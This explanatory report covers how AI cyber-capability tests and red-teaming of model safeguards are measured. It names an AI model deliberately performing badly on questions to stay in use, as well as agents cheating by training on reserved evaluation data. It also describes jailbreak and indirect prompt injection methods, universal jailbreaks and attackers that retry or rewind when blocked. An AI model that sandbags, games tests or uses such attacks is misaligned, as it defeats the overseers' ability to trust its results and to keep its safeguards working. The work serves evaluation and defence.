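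In December 2024, UK AISI and US AISI published their tests of OpenAI's o1. US AISI ran each Cybench task ten times, with a limit of 100 messages per run. o1 solved 34.5% of the tasks on an average attempt and 45% at least once in ten attempts (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the comparison models, solved 29.8% on an average attempt and 35% at least once in ten.

Each figure has a standard error, an estimate of how far it might be from the true value. For o1's score of 45%, it was 8 percentage points. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 40 task scores divided by the square root of 39. Because this formula uses the spread between tasks, the result mainly reflects how much the score might change with a different set of 40 similar tasks. More attempts at the same tasks would hardly have reduced it.

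The error bars in their charts extended one standard error each way, which covers the true value about 68% of the time. A 95% interval is about twice as wide and would have run from 29% to 61%. The two governments now use 95% intervals, at least in the chart published with NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compares how well models write complete exploits for known flaws. A reader who doesn't check which interval a chart uses could easily think the 2024 results were more precise.

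Overlapping error bars can also make a difference between models look less certain than it is. Treating the scores of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as independent gives their 10-point difference a standard error of about 11 points. But both models attempted the same tasks, and o1 solved every task that any other model solved. Comparing the two models task by task reduces the standard error to about 5 points, because the difficulty of the shared tasks cancels out. The evidence for o1's lead is still modest, since it comes from four tasks. In US AISI and UK AISI's results, o1 also solved one cryptography task in only one of ten attempts, and no other model solved it. That one successful run added 2.5 points to o1's score.

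### The joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the most systematic repetition of cyber tasks, carried out by an international network of government institutes to learn about testing methods more than about any particular model. Testers from Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two openly available models, called Model E and Model F, on the 40 Cybench tasks and the 79 tasks of Intercode, an easier set of hacking exercises. By default, the models made ten attempts at each task, with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The testers then varied the temperature, token limit, instructions and tools one at a time.

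Over ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F had both passes and failures on 45 tasks (57%), and Model E on 39 (49%). With only one attempt per task, chance would have decided whether each of these was recorded as a pass or a fail. Cybench was too hard for the models to vary much. In the comparison of instructions, run at temperature 1, the models solved only about 8% and 10% of Cybench tasks under the ordinary instructions. The standard deviations across attempts were between 2 and about 3 points on Cybench, but reached 5.5 points on Intercode with one set of altered instructions.

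Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were not much better than five. This can happen because extra attempts reduce the uncertainty from chance variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from testing only a sample of the possible tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, and an agent's chances of solving them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard error of its score is then 7.9 percentage points with one attempt per task, 5.4 with five, 5.0 with ten and 4.6 with unlimited attempts. Past about five attempts, testers would learn more from adding new tasks than from repeating the same ones.

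That advice applies to the average score. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can complete one especially dangerous task has good reason to run the test well over five times, because an agent with a small chance of success can easily fail ten times in a row.

Seah and colleagues used HiBayES, a statistical framework developed at AISI, to separate the effects of the different settings. It fits hierarchical (multilevel) models, which account for how results are grouped. The analysis groups attempts by task and tasks by benchmark, so it does not treat related runs as independent evidence.

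The best-fitting version was a Beta-Binomial model. It treats successes on a task like heads in a series of coin tosses, but lets the coin's bias vary according to a bell-like or lopsided curve called a beta distribution. The average bias depends on the benchmark, the model, the temperature and the other settings. Each group's estimate also draws on results from related groups, which is known as partial pooling. The more results a group has, the more its estimate depends on them rather than on the average of the other groups.

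The analysis produces 95% credible intervals. Unlike the confidence bounds in the previous section, a credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model and its starting assumptions are sound. Seah and colleagues started by assuming that each setting had no effect, but allowed the data to show a moderate one.

The choice of benchmark affected results far more than any other setting, and most settings had little effect. Model E tended to do better than Model F, but their intervals overlapped slightly. Neither changing the instructions nor removing individual tools had a significant effect. The tool result is weaker than it sounds, because the testers removed the agents' direct access to a tool but not the underlying program, so an agent without its Python tool could still start Python from the command line.

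Higher temperatures made one of the models perform worse, but the published accounts differ on which one. Seah and colleagues name Model E in their analysis but Model F in their recommendations. AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which summarises the work, also names Model F. The detailed evidence suggests it was Model E. When the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried about 142% more distinct commands and its average score fell by 39%. Model F's settings excluded the least likely tokens, which would have limited the effect of a high temperature.

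Even with ten attempts per task, the intervals were still wide when the researchers split the results by temperature, tools or instructions. They recommend that testers always publish the number of attempts and the intervals with a score. The exercise covered only two models, both weak on the harder benchmark, so it is more useful as a guide to testing than as an estimate of how much a current frontier agent would vary.

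### Adding up what several runs find

In both benchmarks in the joint exercise, the agent has to find a single flag, but penetration testers look for as many flaws as possible. An average over runs can leave out what the runs found between them. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, propose a way of testing agents that also measures this combined result.

They tried it on three agent systems: Strix and PentAGI, each with four models, and Claude Code with one. The targets were three deliberately vulnerable web applications in which experts had identified 108 flaws. Each pairing of agent and model attacked each application three times, each from a fresh installation. Another language model then compared the agent's reports with the experts' list, and a matching algorithm made sure no flaw was counted twice.

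The two main measures were recall, the share of the listed flaws that the agent found, and precision, the share of its reports that matched a listed flaw. The F1 score, calculated from the two, is high only if both are high. No combination found all the known flaws in a single run.

Conde and colleagues then merged the reports from the three runs and scored them as one campaign. Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled its recall and remained fairly precise. PentAGI with the same model gained less, and its precision dropped because each run added new false reports. According to Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2*, 75% of the genuine flaws that PentAGI found on one target appeared in all three of its runs, while Strix's findings overlapped much less between runs. Ethiack employs most of the researchers and sells its own penetration-testing agent, which ranks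 first in that post's comparisons.

Strix's variability makes it more dangerous. Its average run looks mediocre, but an attacker could run it several times and keep everything it finds. Extra runs of PentAGI would be less attractive, though still of some value, because the attacker would have to spend time checking its false reports.

Conde and colleagues acknowledge that three runs are few for comparing agents. They recommend two statistics for each comparison. Welch's t-test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the agents were equally good. Cohen's d divides the difference between the averages by the typical variation between runs, and researchers conventionally call a value above 0.8 a large effect. When they compared F1 for PentAGI and Strix, both with Sonnet, the p-value was 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance,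 but d was 2.17. Conde and colleagues argue that anyone who relied on the p-value alone would dismiss a difference that matters in practice.

A high p-value from three runs of each agent is not evidence that the two agents are equal, because with so few runs a difference generally has to be more than twice the variation between runs to pass the 0.05 threshold. Cohen's d can't show whether the agents are equal either, because it is calculated from the same six results. Two identical agents would produce a d of more than 0.8, in one direction or the other, about 38% of the time. More runs would settle whether the agents differ.

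### How AISI reports its ranges

A complete run on a cyber range can take hours, so AISI usually makes only about ten attempts. For The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, AISI publishes the number of attempts that finished and the average number of steps completed. Its charts plot that average against tokens used, with a shaded band from the worst run to the best.

Reporting only an average or a best run leaves out how much the runs varied. The average of 22 steps that AISI reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 includes three complete runs. These account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in all ten attempts, so the seven incomplete runs must have averaged about 18 steps, four fewer than the published average. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) reports a best run of 22 steps, a worst of 11 and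 an average of 15.6, all taken from AISI's paper. Judging that model by its best run alone would have overstated its average performance by about 40%.

The shaded band shows the range from the worst run to the best, which is not a confidence interval. Adding runs can only widen this range or leave it unchanged, whereas a confidence interval gets narrower. A model with a wide band may therefore be erratic, or it may just have had more runs.

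Counts of finished attempts are easier to understand but very imprecise when there are only ten attempts. The last column below applies a standard exact method for proportions to the published counts.

| Model | Range | Attempts that finished | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, first result | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
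| GPT-5.5, later result | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

In the first GPT-5.5 result, reported in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the model succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. A difference of one success in ten attempts is almost no evidence of which model is better, and in the next set of results AISI published, GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10.

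The same AISI post covers a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about 37% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an attack on an industrial control system, is better evidence of progress. No model had finished it before, and the newer version did so three times. AISI concluded that its estimate of the best models' abilities can change with a later version of the same model.

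A few runs are enough to compare models when the difference between them is large. On Zero Energy, AISI saw both Astra models succeed in every run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, so it is clear which models are better at this test without fitting a hierarchical model. The number of runs matters more when comparing the two Astra models with each other.

AISI bases its trend line on its large collection of shorter tasks. It estimates how long human experts would need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It measures the uncertainty in that length with a more elaborate method, a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and then draws runs at random from those recorded for each task. It recalculates the length and repeats the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the error bar,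 which covers chance variation in both the runs and the choice of tasks.

For the strongest models, these error bars had become very large by May 2026. Only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Repeating those tasks would not show where the model starts to fail. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Redrawing tasks and runs cannot correct errors in those estimates.

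### Errors that repeat

Repeating a test reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct a fault in the test that affects every run in the same direction. Both models in the joint exercise failed one Intercode task in all ten attempts. From the scores alone, the task would appear to be too hard for them. When Seah and colleagues read the records, they found that the agent had tried to download a file it needed, but the test environment had failed to find the address. The same file opened normally in a web browser.

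On another task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this for 4 failures in 10 attempts. A search for typical error messages found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Many of the affected tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults may not have caused all of those failures. But the scores may be too low, and more attempts in the same environment would have made testers more confident in them without correcting the error.

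Weak tools have a similar effect. The early version of o1 that the two governments tested had trouble formatting its commands, so the testers rewrote their instructions and added simple ways to recover from errors. The testers warn in their report that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher, and that the error bars do not cover changes in the agent's design. Repeating the test with the same agent makes the estimate of that agent's ability more precise, but does not show how the model would perform with a better one.

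Grading errors can raise or lower a score. In the tests by Conde and colleagues, when an agent found a real flaw missing from the experts' list, it was counted as a false report. They recommend that experts periodically review unmatched reports, add any real flaws to the list and rescore all the agents. They also checked their automated grader against 50 reports that people had judged, and the model they chose got about one wrong on average. That is reassuring, although 50 selected reports are a small sample.

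Cheating is harder to deal with because it can look like unusual skill. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka traced how each of the 312 delivered programs had used its data and found that 10 broke the rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation. Those 10 included the seven highest scorers in the experiment. Removing them barely changed the differences between the pairings' averages, but it lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Testers measuring capability commonly report the best of many runs, which makes them especially likely to report a run in which the agent cheated.

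Abdelnabi and colleagues want security testers to publish the worst result, how much results vary and how often serious failures occur, as well as the average. They also suggest hiding random strings, called canaries, in parts of the test system that a legitimate attempt would not need to access. If a canary appears in an agent's output, the tester knows to discard the score, even if the agent has achieved it many times.

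## Why a low success rate can still be dangerous

An average success rate describes how an agent typically performs, but an attacker who can retry without penalty needs only one success. An agent that succeeds in 2% of runs has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. To rule out such an attack, a tester needs an upper limit on what the agent could achieve with all the attempts, tools and money an attacker might use. Even a precise success rate doesn't provide that limit if it was measured with only one set of tools and one budget.

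### What an attacker can do with $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimated how much an attacker with little money could improve an agent. They assume the attacker has a model that anyone can download and modify, a fixed amount of computing time, and no help from experts or stronger models. The attacker can let the agent try more often or work for longer, and can change its instructions, its training or the way it organises its work. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking is well suited to this kind of improvement because attackers can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and could earn enough to pay for many failed attempts.

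Whether an attacker can retry without consequences depends on the target. In what Wei and colleagues call a non-stateful environment, the attacker can restore the starting conditions or work on identical copies, for example when analysing a program on their own computer, so failed attempts leave no trace. A stateful environment keeps a record of earlier actions, like a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. To simplify the analysis, Wei and colleagues give the attacker a single attempt in stateful environments, so any improvement has to come beforehand.

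Researchers tested an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 tasks from Intercode, the easier of the two benchmarks in the joint testing exercise. The unmodified agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt. The attacker's budget was less than $36, enough for eight hours on one H100, a graphics chip used for AI. The most effective strategy raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%. That figure counts a task as solved if any attempt worked, so some of the gain comes from having more attempts.

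An attacker who revised the agent's instructions after each failure did better than one who repeated the same attempt. The usual pass@k calculation assumes nothing changes between runs, so it understates the risk from an attacker who learns from failures. None of the seven earlier assessments that Wei and colleagues compared with their own let the attacker improve the agent between attempts.

The gains shrank with more attempts, and agents sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. Retraining or reorganising an agent before the attack took more computing, so a small computing budget was less useful when the attacker had only one attempt. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep increasing the number and length of attempts until the results stop improving, and publish evidence that the results have levelled off.

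The model is weak by current standards and the tasks come from a competition for high-school students, so the 40% gain does not predict how much today's agents would improve. An agent that already solves nearly all the tasks has little room to improve. But the experiment shows that a developer cannot treat an unmodified agent's score as the most that a poorly funded attacker could achieve.

### The price of one success

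Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring this risk in dollars. Its "expected cost per success" is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs an average of 1/p runs, costing an average of c/p in total, to succeed once.

Suppose one agent succeeds in 2% of runs at $1 a run, and another succeeds in 50% of runs at $400 a run. On average, the first costs $50 per success and the second costs $800, so the agent with the much lower success rate is 16 times cheaper to use. An attacker using the first agent has an even chance of success within 35 runs and a 95% chance within 149 runs, which together cost less than one run of the second agent.

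Irregular reports two results from its tests of a leading model. On a task that involved exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a task that involved exploiting a publicly known flaw and moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat such tasks as practically solved.

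That is reasonable if the attacker can retry freely, but the dollar figures are less precise than they look. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that is where the figure comes from, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from about $190 to $38,000.

The cost also depends on when the attacker gives up on a run. Successful runs of the network task cost only $7.15 on average, because a run stops when it succeeds, while a failing run can continue to the limit. If every success had come before its run had cost $15, an attacker who stopped all runs at $15 would have paid at most about $360 per success. Stopping too early would lose some successes. When AISI and Irregular plotted cost per success against budget for difficult tasks, the cost first fell and then rose. AISI recommends calculating cost per success at several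 budgets, since a single badly chosen limit can make an attack look more expensive than it is.

If no run succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated. Irregular asks testers to publish how much they spent before stopping, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. With 95% confidence, the rule of three puts the expected cost per success at no less than about a third of the total spent. For a tester who spent $10,000 on a few hundred failed runs, that minimum is about $3,300. It applies only to the agent as tested, and an attacker with better tools might pay less.

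Irregular notes that an attack costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests publishing token counts as well as dollar costs so that readers can update the figures. An unskilled attacker may pay more than the tester did because they can't reproduce the tester's tools.

Irregular sells evaluations, so it benefits if developers decide they need longer, more expensive tests. The arithmetic is sound regardless, and AISI also calls the measure useful, although in joint work with Irregular.

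### When failed attempts have consequences

These calculations assume that a failure costs the attacker only the price of the run. Irregular accepts that this is wrong for a state-backed group attacking one particular system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders, close off the route or cause a political crisis. Such a group needs a high chance of success within a few attempts. The calculations are better suited to criminals who attack many systems and don't much mind which ones they get into.

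Suppose each failed attempt carries a 20% chance that the defenders notice and permanently shut the attacker out. An agent that succeeds in 2% of attempts, and keeps trying until it gets in or is shut out, will get in about 9% of the time, compared with 83% for an agent that succeeds in half of its attempts. The per-attempt success rate therefore matters a great deal against a single defended target. But if the attacker has 30 similar targets that do not share warnings with one another, even the weaker agent has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

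Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, show how a defence can make later attempts harder. They built a network of eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial intrusion detection and response product, and attacked it repeatedly with an automated penetration tester made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. In early trials, alerts from previous runs accumulated until the product rated the machines as high-risk. It then restricted user accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacker's actions. Several runs in a row produced almost no results, and Prinos and Brush had to clear the alerts between experiments to get usable measurements. A company under attack would have no reason to clear them, so an estimate based on runs that start without old alerts would overstate an intruder's chances.

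Some controls work even against a first attempt. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents with limited access to a compromised computer could keep a foothold after losing their original credentials and after the system restarted. Five agents, given the same basic tools and three attempts at each task, succeeded on 27.6% to 42.4% of 203 tasks. On the 128 tasks to which the researchers could add realistic security controls, success rates with the controls on were 5.5% to 13.3%. That is a large reduction, but the best agent still succeeded on about one task in eight. The researchers also did not count successes that damaged the computer's legitimate services, though some attackers would not mind causing such damage.

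Even without a defender, retries help more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long run with splitting it between ten shorter ones. On medical and expert-knowledge questions, which the models answered without tools, splitting raised the success rate by 28 and 19 percentage points. On a mathematics benchmark and two software benchmarks, where the models worked through many steps with tools, the gain was only 3 to 6 points. Newer models generally gained less, and three of them did worse on the mathematics benchmark with ten short runs.

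McFadyen and colleagues did not make this comparison for hacking tasks, but hacking is more like the software tasks than like answering questions. An attacker with a fixed budget may therefore do better to let one run continue than to keep starting again. A tester who does many short runs may also miss an attack that a single long run would complete.

Retrying is also less useful to someone who can't recognise a success. Letting models submit further answers to the expert-knowledge questions raised the success rate by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not. Attackers often get this feedback from the target, since they can see whether they have gained access.

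An agent that succeeds in the laboratory may still fail on a real network. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in real use. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that people testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in real environments say the models may still need considerable human expertise to work well. That need would hold back novices more than professional criminals, who have the expertise. Both accounts predate the Astra models' success on AISI's hardest range, which had no security team.

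Adding defenders can make a laboratory test more like an attack on a real network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI agents that strengthen a simulated network, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. Attackers and defenders can run on the same models, so the test should get harder as models improve. The results would then also depend on the quality of the defender, and a tester who used a poor defender could still overestimate the danger.

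### The elicitation gap

Defences may mean that a laboratory result overstates the danger, but the result may also understate it if the model had poor tools or a small budget. Testers call this second problem the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the capability they measure and what the same model could do with better tools, better instructions or a larger budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) credits AISI and two research organisations, METR and Apollo Research, with identifying this gap. Apollo had observed that models that fail without tools often succeed with them.

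Because of this gap, a model can become more dangerous after release without anyone changing it. Its developer tests it with the tools and techniques known at the time. Other people then build better tools, learn which instructions work and pay less for each token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside groups have reportedly used improved tools to find greater cyber capability in some models than pre-release tests had shown. If the model is available to download, people can also retrain it.

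Early measurements found that the gap was very large. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, revisited a benchmark published by Meta and raised success on one type of task from 5% to 100% with simple changes to the agent. On a harder type, success rose from 24% to 76%. On Intercode, Petrov, Volkov and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade worked on the agent for five weeks and raised the reported success rate of the model GPT-4o from 40% to 92%.

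Petrov and Volkov then invited other teams to compete, in case one group's assumptions were limiting the results. They had chosen the 20 challenges in the first competition so that one of Palisade's own agents would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven competing agents each solved 19. In a second competition, with 62 challenges, an outside team's agent solved 20 while Palisade's best agent solved 5. Petrov and Volkov say their tools were not designed to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. The teams may have used different models, so tools may not explain the whole difference. But a tester who had entered only Palisade's agents would have put AI's success rate at 8% instead of 32%.

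The records of failed runs can show whether better tools might help. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks in many tests. It also mentions cases where OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on scientific questions to stay in use. Better tools alone would not correct a score lowered in that way.

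In 2026, higher token limits have let models complete much longer tasks. AISI found that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert about 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that task length to about 14 hours. About 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks were solved only with limits above 10 million tokens.

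A low token limit affects results most on the longest tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, the estimated trend in cyber capability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that keeps the same limit from one model to the next may therefore underestimate both the latest model's capability and the rate of improvement.

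Better tools made less difference in the tests by Chen and colleagues. When they replaced their basic tools with the developers' own coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 42.4% to 44.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 40.4% to 43.7%. These comparisons leave out tasks that the coding agents' safety rules blocked in all three attempts. If those tasks count as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate falls to 39.9%, below its rate with the basic tools. Recent models may depend less on specialised tools than GPT-4o did, but this evidence comes from one benchmark, and the researchers did not spend weeks tailoring an agent to it.

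*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) recommends that regulators consider only the best result anyone has obtained from a model, and treats a refusal to attempt a task as a failure of elicitation. This is sensible for judging what an attacker could do, but it favours lucky results. Suppose a tester tries five set-ups ten times each, and all five have a true success rate of 20%. The best of the five will score about 35% on average. Rerunning that set-up would give a fairer estimate of its success rate. Any genuine success in the first runs would still prove that the task was possible.

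None of this gives the tester a firm upper limit on what a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models in their capture-the-flag data were still improving noticeably as they neared the 50-million-token limit. They used one simple agent design for their main experiments and describe the results as a conservative lower bound. A model may also stop improving because of a time limit or poor handling of its memory rather than a lack of ability. To find the smallest token budget that makes a test informative, AISI is checking whether a model can still reach harder tasks when it gets more tokens.

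## What red-teaming of safeguards can show

Most of the tests described so far measured agents with their safeguards switched off. Anyone who wants to misuse a released agent must also get past its refusals and filters. Developers find out how hard this is through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the safeguards fail. A red team uses each response to choose its next input, as a real attacker would, whereas a fixed test gives every model the same inputs however it responds.

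Besides jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user, red teams try agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent reads. Some of the most detailed public figures are about hijacking, and the measurement problems are much the same for both, though jailbreaks are the more obvious danger with an agent that can hack. The joint exercise by Seah and colleagues also included hijacking tasks, but the attacks stayed the same however the agents reacted.

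### Repeating an attack and adapting it

In January 2025, US AISI, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of how easily attackers could hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Technical Blog* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and that the model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model, using one set of office tasks to design them and another to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they were not designed for.

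CAISI then measured the effect of repetition. It chose five malicious goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% over 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, almost all would have succeeded at least once, so about a fifth of the attacks probably failed every time. Even those might work on up to about 11% of attempts, by the calculation used for a clean record of runs.

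Adapting the attacks raised the success rate by 70 percentage points, and repeating them raised it by 23. The two experiments used different tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a tester who only repeats old attacks probably misses the larger effect.

### Public competitions

A small team may run out of ideas, so developers and governments also pay the public to attack models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition that the company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and every model failed on every type of behaviour that participants targeted.

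Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of about 3.4%. The researchers report an average of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions. They also replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. A single attack caused a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten attacks the share approached 100% for most models. These attacks had all worked before, so the result shows how quickly someone with a collection of working attacks can succeed, but not how long it takes to build the collection.

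A later competition was harder because participants usually had to make the hijacked agent hide what it had done from its user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that participants broke all 13 models at least once and that the more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

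Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate. The rate would have fallen if participants had been running out of weaknesses to exploit. But many successes were variations on one idea. One participant's template, with minor changes of wording, accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Participants therefore tried fewer different ideas than the number of attempts suggests.

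Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Many did not work reliably even against the model they had originally broken, although for the Claude and GPT models at least half of these reruns succeeded. Participants saw the agent's response before they submitted an attack for judging, so the collection probably includes attacks that succeeded only by chance.

A fixed test built from old attacks on weak models can make a stronger model look safer than it is. In the reruns, attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

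### What the developers reported

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with new classifiers to block hacking requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks that unlock a single task from universal ones, which unlock most or all tasks. The company expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though not to be perfect. Most testers worked on tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failed attempt would reflect the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability.

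| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking queries within hours; later, sometimes several steps of a malicious task, but no reliable completion of long ones |
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more seeking a universal one | An exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
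| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | None |
| ALICE | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |

The public bounty and most of the outside firms' work targeted an older model, Opus 4.8, with nearly the same safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that the two set-ups were not identical. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that red teams test systems as developers will deploy them.

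The public bounty involved the most attempts, but 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, so many were probably small variations on earlier ones. Participants also could not automate their attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after a block. The private bounty did target Fable 5, but its 2,000 submissions add little evidence. If Fable 5 failed as rarely as Opus 4.8 did in the public bounty, there would be a 96% chance of finding no failures in that many submissions. If it failed 25 times as often, the chance would still be 37%.

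Two tests of Fable 5's launch safeguards show that a fixed test and red-teaming can give different results. An unnamed partner combined single harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. UK AISI's red-teamers, who could develop their own attack, got answers to single hacking queries within a few hours.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help without refusing. It could split a task into pieces, continue for up to 400 turns, and return to an earlier point when blocked. SC Media reports that the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic called the tasks mostly simple and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic ones. That statement leaves out Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit, which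 used Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards.

According to Digital Watch, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI extended its defences to cover more of the universal jailbreaks that its automated red-teaming had found.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one portion of its automated red-teaming took about 200,000 hours of computing, measured as time on an A100, an older AI chip. This figure counts only the work of the model under attack. The attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which outsiders cannot. Older jailbreaks no longer led to working exploits on the benchmark OpenAI used. New searches found further jailbreaks that did elicit help with developing exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures but does not say how many jailbreaks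 it found.

Four private firms also attacked Astra and received feedback on which stage of the defences had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover both how much prohibited behaviour an attack unlocks and how much it impairs the model's abilities. OpenAI does not report how many hours the firms spent or how many attempts they made, so readers cannot tell how much weight to give their failure.

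The 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for Astra comes from a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI had instructed automated attackers to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes Astra's score more convincing. But the attackers did not adapt their prompts to Astra's answers, and the test left out the classifiers that protect the released product.

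### What a failed search implies

A reproducible jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a weakness, however little effort it took to find. If the red team finds no weakness, that result is informative only to the extent that the team would probably have found one if it existed.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its safeguards have a serious weakness. If a red team would find such a weakness 90% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that probability to 9%. The probability falls to 33% if the team would find the weakness half of the time, and to 49% if it would find it only 5% of the time. If a second team also had a 50% chance of finding the weakness and found nothing, the probability would fall from 33% to 20%, provided its search was independent of the first. If the second team only repeated what the first had tried, the probability would hardly change.

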